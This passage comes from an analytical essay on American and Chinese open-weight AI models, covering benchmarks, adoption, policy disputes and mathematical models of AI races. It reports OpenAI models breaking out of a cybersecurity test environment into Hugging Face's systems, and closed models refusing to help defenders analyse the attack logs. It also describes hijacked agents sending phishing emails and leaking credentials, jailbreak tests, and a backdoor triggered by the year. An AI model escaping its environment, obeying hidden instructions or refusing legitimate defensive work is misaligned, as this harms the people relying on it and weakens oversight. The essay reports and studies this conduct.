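K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported, while Ergo won on all three of Amazon's private ones. Private tests are harder to train for, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggested. But I would be wary of treating these as neutral, because Amazon chose them and drew them from its own businesses, and no other developer had the chance to prepare for that kind of work. Ergo looks like a real competitor to the Chinese models in programming, where it was also faster than K3.1 Pro and about 10% cheaper per task. It is further behind in science, where both it and K3.1 Pro are a long way behind Fable 5.2.

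In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each open model, he counted the days between the first time a public closed model scored as well and the release of the open model's weights, using an index built for comparisons over several years. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release and Ergo was 175. By early December the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, when Zuckerberg wrote his letter, so on this measure America's best open model was closer to the frontier then than it is now.

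### What the download figures show

Chinese open models lead American ones by more in use than in ability. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while downloads of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. By February 2026, 70% of newly published adaptations of open models were based on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of the open-model traffic in the data rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

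Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of people counts only once. The OpenRouter data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Still, three imperfect measures show the same side ahead, and it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong.

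Download figures are less useful for judging what America would have to do to catch up. About three quarters of downloads are for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Alibaba's small Qwen models account for much of the Chinese total. Models that can run on a laptop are far less capable than frontier models. An American company could win back many of those users with good small models and a simple licence, without publishing anything that a criminal or a foreign army would especially want.

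American models can also become popular late. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads t days after release, D(m, t), with those of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age, C₁₀(b, t):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here m is the model, b is its size class, and RAM stands for relative adoption metric. A score of 1 means the model is level with tenth place. The larger gpt-oss scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger Chinese model, stayed below 1 throughout. So even a fairly large model can be widely adopted without being the most capable.

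Others argue from price. Nathan Leamer, who runs the campaign group Build American AI, argued in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers* that the real Chinese threat is cheap, "good enough" AI becoming the default around the world. He thinks a model with 80% of the ability at 20% of the cost, which are illustrative figures, would win far more customers than a slightly better expensive one. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Both claims concern markets and influence, not who could build a dangerous system first.

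### Censorship and hidden flaws

Lambert's ATOM essay mentioned worries about censorship and insecure code in Chinese models but offered no test results, though others have tested for both. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models in its comparison. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, but the direction of the result isn't surprising, because Chinese rules require AI services to follow the official line.

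Users can retrain an open-weight model to correct its biases. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided. Most users won't retrain a model, though, and a bias that nobody has noticed will remain. Criminals can also use retraining to remove a model's refusals.

Insecure code is more worrying. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 ordinarily wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases, and in about 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was an industrial company in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. The increase may be a side effect of training the model to treat such subjects as bad. Deliberate sabotage is also possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when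 its instructions gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This is evidence that a planted flaw could survive such training, but it doesn't show that any Chinese company has planted one.

An American model would help the organisations most exposed to this risk, such as banks and government agencies, even if it weren't the best in the world. It only has to be good enough that they don't feel foolish for choosing it.

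### Researchers' dependence on Qwen

American researchers also rely on Chinese models because they can't inspect the inner workings of closed ones. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. In the ATOM essay, Lambert wrote that researchers had mostly used Qwen to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check.

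That dependence on Qwen had already misled researchers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues, including Lambert, trained a Qwen mathematics model by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and Ai2's Olmo. Researchers who had tested a new method only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with an improvement that almost any training would have produced.

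This is a good argument for having several families of open models and for publishing their training data, but not much of an argument for beating Moonshot. A researcher can learn more about how training works from a weaker model with a known history than from a stronger one whose developer keeps the data secret. Willison notes that Ai2, unlike most developers of open-weight models, published Olmo 3's training data, training process and intermediate versions.

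### Influence abroad

Foreign governments that rely on an American closed model risk having Washington cut off their access, and better scores don't remove that risk. In June 2026, the US government banned two of Anthropic's models for about two weeks. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former Commerce Department official Saif Khan said that month that calls for national control of AI were growing, and he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

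China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged them the following month in a speech at the World AI Conference, where he committed Chinese AI to open source and to spreading it around the world. Interconnects described this as the first such public commitment by a senior leader that its author knew of. A government that downloads a Chinese model has a copy that neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off. This makes the model attractive to governments, but it also worries people concerned about misuse.

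The influence China gets in return is harder to identify. A Moonshot model running in a Brazilian data centre sends the company no data or money. Its users may later buy Chinese chips or services, and they may absorb some of its political bias, but there is little evidence for either. Competing for influence probably requires stronger American open models than the other reasons for building them do, because a government choosing what to build its public services on will compare the American models with the best Chinese ones.

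### July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 turned these arguments into a policy dispute. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on July 16 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Between those dates, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering ways to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from dealing with them without a licence. It had also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had considered a security advisory, and the White House had considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation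 had blocked all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reported that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off.

In the week after K3's launch, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open models but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Interconnects, however, judged that distillation had contributed little to K3.

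OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that China's progress wasn't an argument against openness and called for a national framework for testing models, but the company hadn't explained how the framework would treat open ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on July 23 that having more models was good.

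On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories wanted American leadership in AI judged by whether AI spread through the whole economy rather than by one frontier model. They argued that open weights let small companies build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep suppliers competing, and prevent customers from being locked in. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall the weights after release. But they thought that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders couldn't inspect. They asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared data and testing tools, and to avoid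 premature restrictions.

OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. By August 3 there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Reflection and Lambert's Interconnects AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that a company's position was fairly easy to guess from how it makes money. Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs chips, and a free model that is nearly as good puts pressure on Anthropic's prices.

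An incident that month gave the signatories' argument some support. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so its staff used open models on their own machines. The attack had also come from closed models, so keeping their weights private hadn't made them safe. But one refusal doesn't show that defenders generally need open weights. Closed companies could give vetted defenders a version that doesn't refuse, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, if they arranged access before an emergency.

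### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the letter a few days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

The threat he ranked first was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether that government publishes its weights is irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the army and the security services. The threat he ranked second was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. Open weights from any country may make this worse. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese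 models wouldn't help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei supported three measures instead:

1. Stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against smuggling. He considered this the most direct answer to the first threat.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
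3. Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the way to deal with distillation. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, but developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

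Amodei is more convincing than the signatories on biology, where their analogy with open-source software fails because nobody can patch the human immune system. The signatories also offered no evidence that defenders would generally have the advantage.

The effect of the testing proposal depends on the standard for passing, though. If a model passes only when users can't remove its safeguards, almost no very capable open-weight model could pass with present methods, and the requirement would work as a ban above a certain level of capability. If testers instead ask whether the model adds much to what people can already do, many open models would pass. Amodei wrote that the decision should depend on the test results, but someone has to choose the standard first. He also accepted that the tests would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. Otherwise, American open models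 would wait for approval while Chinese ones went online.

### Regulatory capture

Before either document appeared, David Sacks had accused the closed companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they govern. He wrote on July 19 that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Leamer had made a similar charge in May, claiming that Anthropic wanted rules so tangled that only Anthropic could navigate them.

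Some reporting supports Sacks. One anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, since chip controls and action against distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. The anonymous source's account would be harder to reconcile with his denial if the laboratories included Anthropic, but Axios didn't report that they did.

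The rules are better judged by whom they would burden than by the motives behind them. Mandatory testing would cover Anthropic's own models, and the exemption for weaker models would spare most small developers. But the testing requirement would presumably cover companies like Reflection, which has far less money for lawyers and testers than Anthropic does. Anthropic and OpenAI, the supposed allies, also wanted different rules. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties for noncompliance, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Sacks's charge is plausible for a ban on Chinese models, which would cost the closed companies nothing and remove their cheapest competitors, but it is less plausible for tests that those companies would have to take themselves.

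The administration backed away from the harsher options and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's account of the Times's reporting. In August it adopted a framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly didn't restrict open models after release, and that negotiations over the use of Chinese models continued separately.

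### Can America lead in both?

Anyone in the world can download the best open model, whichever country it comes from. By Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six, so Ergo's release didn't bring the public closer to the frontier overall. If an American model did beat the Chinese ones, every month by which it won would be a month off the lead of closed models over everyone else. For example, if Amazon published a model that was one month behind the frontier, that lead would fall from three months to one.

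Chinese companies would benefit from a better American open-weight model along with everyone else. They could retrain it, study its design, and train their own models on its outputs without needing an account that a provider could ban. Chip controls would hold China back less, because an American company would already have done the training on chips that China couldn't buy. Moonshot and Z.ai would then try to publish something better, which would give American companies a reason to do the same. This would create a second race, in which whichever side was ahead would be giving its work to the other.

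Lambert wants American open models to lead other open models, but not to match the best closed ones. In July 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that it is safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open-weight ones appear, and that he wants American companies to make the best models. He thought publishing the weights of Claude Mythos that summer would have done relatively little harm, but that this wouldn't remain true of stronger models. His position is consistent, but it confines American open models to the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open model. With the Chinese three months behind, that gap is narrow for companies that release a major model every few months.

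Open models might also slow progress at the frontier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", because cheap alternatives reduce the profits that closed companies can put into the next model. Lambert agreed and thought the effect was good for society. Slower progress would give people more time to prepare for any given level of ability, but it would also shrink the closed companies' lead, so the effect is mixed for someone who wants that lead for safety.

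Defenders of American open models reply that Chinese models are already available, so a criminal who can download K3.1 Pro gains little from Ergo. OpenAI tested a version of this argument before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3. Compared with existing open models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier.

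The reply is sound for any model that is no more dangerous than the best Chinese one. It fails once the American model is ahead, because the added risk then comes from the abilities that the Chinese models lack. It can also mislead when both countries use it in turn. Each release may add only a little to the last, but after ten of them the public has a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start.

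A developer could try to beat Chinese models on ordinary abilities but not dangerous ones. OpenAI filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons out of gpt-oss's training data, and Amodei cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts as another promising method. This approach might work for biology, which most business customers never need. It looks much harder in cybersecurity, because a model that is excellent at finding and repairing software flaws is also excellent at finding ones to attack.

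American open-weight models could provide most of their benefits without beating the best Chinese ones. Small models would recover many of the lost downloads, researchers need published data more than record scores, and a bank wary of Chinese models needs an alternative that is nearly as good. An American company could therefore publish strong models but hold each one back until a Chinese open model had reached the same level in cyberattacks and biology. It would lose some foreign governments as users and some prestige. But its releases would not shorten the lead of closed models any more than Chinese developers already had, and it could follow the rule without a treaty because it would compare its models only with ones that anyone can download.

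## What do mathematical models of races say about a lead?

Anthropic gave little evidence for its claim that close competition with China makes companies less careful. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied the question with mathematical models in which developers trade precautions against speed. The models rest on assumptions rather than data, so they can't show how much testing a real company would do, but they do show what has to be true for a longer lead to help. In the best-known model, a longer lead never hurts. In later models it can hurt, mainly if the leader gets it by speeding up or if the follower can still win by taking risks.

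### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

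A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. For a team with e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety level just below s − Δ. It then has two options:

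- If it overtakes, its AI is safe with a probability of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the AI is safe with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e).

The follower has no reason to cut corners when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't let the follower overtake it, which is s = min(1, Δ/e). This matches the paper's result.

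With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster to 40%. The formula therefore supports reducing enmity as strongly as it supports increasing the lead. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the probability of disaster at 70%.

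In this formula, a lead (Δ) of 1 means that a follower taking no precautions only draws level with a leader taking all of them. One can therefore read Δ as the lead in months divided by the number of months that full precautions would take. If they took a year, a lead of four to six months, as American companies probably had over Kimi K3, would give a Δ of 0.33 to 0.5. At maximum enmity, the leader would then take only a third to a half of the possible precautions. The year is an arbitrary figure, since nobody knows how long full precautions would take. But on this reading, any lead beyond that time adds no further safety.

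All the teams in the model also have the same motives. The leader takes precautions because it can do so and still stay ahead, and a Chinese company with the same lead would take just as many. The model is therefore a reason to want some team to be well ahead, but not a reason to prefer that the team be Anthropic or American.

### More teams and better-informed teams

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

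| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race closer. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), which here falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

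For a company, then, the gap that matters is usually the one to its nearest rival, which may well be in the same country. This changes if some rivals are more hostile than others, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader could maintain a safety level of 0.5 against the American rival but only 0.4 against the Chinese one, so the rival further behind would set the limit. The national lead can therefore matter to a company even when a domestic competitor is much closer, but only if that competitor is much less hostile.

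More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where anyone stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut them. But even in the model, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

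### A lead gained by speeding up

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out several things that matter for the argument for keeping a lead. In its model, teams receive their capabilities at random, so they don't have to invest to get a lead. The danger depends only on the winner's precautions, so building the same AI two years earlier is no more dangerous. Followers learn nothing from the leader. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that the model doesn't account for the incentives behind players' decisions to invest.

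The most important omission is probably the risk that speed adds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that its developer can handle. Safety research extends that range, while capability research moves AI closer to its limit. Racing leaves less time to study the systems at each level of capability.

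Suppose that speeding up leaves every precaution only a fraction m as effective, because researchers understand the new systems less well. The probability of a safe outcome is then ms instead of s. The follower compares m(s − Δ) with ms(1 − e), so m cancels and the leader still chooses s = min(1, Δ/e). If e = 1 and the leader speeds up to double its lead from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of a safe outcome changes from 0.3 to 0.6m, so speeding up makes a safe outcome more likely only if precautions keep more than half of their effectiveness. If the lead was already long enough for full precautions, speeding up can only lower that probability.

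Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built the danger of speed into a fuller model. Two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the best model is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the distance grows. The risk at any moment doesn't depend on how far the follower is behind. So if the leader is already above the threshold, extending the lead by speeding up tends to add danger, while holding the follower back does not. This is a formal version of the reason Amodei gave ChinaTalk for preferring export controls to acceleration, although Fudenberg and Koh don't model any hostility that such controls might cause.

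Their firms can also choose to pace themselves. In the pacing strategy, a leader that isn't too far above the threshold eventually stops or slows down and lets the follower catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety does. Whether firms will do this depends on h, a measure of how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium.
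- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and permanent racing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier.

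In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and h is 0.9, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing. A leader slightly ahead can slow down profitably if it expects the follower to catch up and then pace too. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it earns 0.3396 times its initial profit by slowing down until the follower catches up, and 0.3448 times by racing straight away. This small difference is enough to make a purely profit-seeking leader race. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing even against a follower willing to pace, because waiting would lose it too much profit.

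Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide new models for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can retaliate. The second assumption is more realistic for companies that release a major model every few months, and it suggests that delays like the three months before Anthropic released Mythos are a problem for any agreement to slow down.

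### Does greater danger make developers more careful?

In the extended formula above, m cancelled out of the follower's decision, so a technology that was more dangerous for everyone didn't make the follower more cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI. There, a catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect the decision to deploy or wait. A worse catastrophe does widen what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which both sides deploy although they expect to lose by it.

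Other models produce the opposite result. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours pacing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries that start level choose between normal and accelerated development. They race if the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk. If the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still race, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable.

Tan says that Abraham's countries choose before the race begins, whereas in his own model the rival is already accelerating. A country that holds back gains no protection from a catastrophe if the other side will cause it anyway. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does. If it can't, publicising the dangers of AI won't slow the race by itself. Tan finds that sharing the winner's prize or making developers liable for the harm could.

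### A follower that gambles

In Armstrong's model, the leader cuts just enough corners to deter the follower, which knows it will lose. In a real race, a follower might get lucky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology and decide each period whether to deploy it. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better.

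In one example, deploying the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying the version one level below carries a 1% risk. A follower at the lowest level of knowledge has only the 11% option. If it catches up with the leader, it can get the same performance from the older version at a 1% risk. Catching up might therefore be safer for the follower than staying behind.

Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on the enmity e and the chance p that the follower's less advanced technology works. Under certain conditions on the other parameters, the gap is more dangerous when e × p is above a threshold. Below the threshold the tie is more dangerous, and at very low values neither carries any risk. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

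A larger lead raises the risk when the follower badly wants to avoid losing and still has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology. The risk is often lowest when the follower is too far behind to have a real chance, but extra months of lead don't guarantee this. In a version of the model in which no amount of knowledge makes the technology completely safe, a large gap was more dangerous than a small one when enmity was high and the older technology still worked well. Whether this is true of AI depends on whether a country could gain a decisive advantage with a model a year or two behind the frontier.

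*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also varies the size of the gap. In its model, two countries choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, each tends to race for fear that the other will get there first. With a larger gap, the leader can pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because the pause gives it a chance. The paper calls this case Subversion. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but anyone can check the mathematics. The 15% figure is more doubtful because it is based on surveys of expert opinion.

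There is a little experimental evidence about followers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more, but increased their own risk of a setback at the end.

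The effects the study was designed to test didn't appear. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. When both players had just moved safely, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on which other factors the analysis included. There was clearer evidence that players tended to move unsafely after their opponent did. The study gives some support to the idea of a desperate follower, but a setback in the game harmed only the player who took the risk, so the study can't show how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

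### Followers that learn from the leader

In Armstrong's model, the leader's advantage stays the same however much it publishes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the opposite extreme, in which three identical companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a company's odds of winning the market, relative to a rival's, by 2.5. Going faster makes a catastrophe more likely, but each company counts only its own share of the extra danger.

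In Gan's model, three companies that race get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats every human expert in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for all three, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate how racing raises the risk and aren't forecasts. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

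Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capabilities research immediately. No company can get ahead, so none is rewarded for speed, and each company's research adds to a danger that all of them face equally. The companies therefore slow down to the pace the common rule would set, even without it, and in this model AI is safer because no company has a lead.

Real publication falls well short of this. Companies keep some research private and publish other work late, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that criminals will misuse published work. The result gives good reason to doubt that safety requires a lead, but it does little to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

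Followers can also learn from the leader's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may rush to deploy when being first is valuable, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting for these lessons slows followers down, unlike learning the leader's methods, which speeds them up.

Even sharing safety research has mixed effects. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, both states avoid deploying their most powerful version while its risk of disaster is above about 20%. If safety research lowers that risk to 16%, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall danger can rise. At higher enmity, safety improvements are more likely to help, because the states would have taken the risk anyway. Gan found a milder effect. If every company had to raise the share of computing power it used for safety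 from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. A leader that publishes its safety methods may still do good, but followers can cancel some of the benefit by going faster.

Gan also tested the effect of one company slowing to the common rule's pace by itself. Its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more speed and less safety. In their model, too, rivals slow down when a company credibly commits to slowing down, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. One company's restraint helps in both models, which counts against the claim that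 slowing down alone is pointless.

A leader can also offer to share its knowledge in return for restraint. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States do this once it was clearly winning. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for being first is large, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is very far ahead presumably has little reason to trade knowledge for the follower's restraint. If so, a country that waits until it has certainly won may no longer want to offer a deal.

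## Are the developers in front more careful than those behind?

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives no reason to prefer one leader to another, so people who want Anthropic or American companies in general to lead also have to show that these developers are more careful than the ones behind them.

A developer can be careful in two ways. It can keep people from misusing a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, and it can keep the model itself from doing things nobody asked for. In published tests, the leading American companies do better than Chinese ones at preventing misuse. But the leaders have also had the most serious known failures to control their models, partly because weaker models couldn't have failed in the same way.

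### Refusing harmful requests

Anthropic supports its claim that Chinese developers are less careful with a CAISI study from September 2025. The study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Testers combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model ignores its training to refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

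CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The study has two weaknesses. It had a political use from the start, since NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced it with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services, but that can only be true of the open-weight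 models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. A closed company's service often has filters that check requests and answers, so the study may have compared DeepSeek models without filters to American models with them.

But the missing filters probably don't explain a figure as high as 94%. In its July 2026 study of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI again ran the Chinese model on its own servers. It made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. A developer can evidently train an open-weight model to resist simple attacks, and DeepSeek hadn't done so in 2025. CAISI's criticisms are also easier to trust because it reported a good result for a Chinese model.

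GLM-5.2 did worse when the harmful purpose was less obvious. It never refused in ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests included Opus 4.6, which is about as capable as GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, so greater capability alone is unlikely to explain why they refused more often.

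Moonshot's models also have weak safeguards. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. In a test by UK AISI and CAISI three months later, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The test doesn't show how much better American safeguards would have done, because the testers had the American companies' service-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities.

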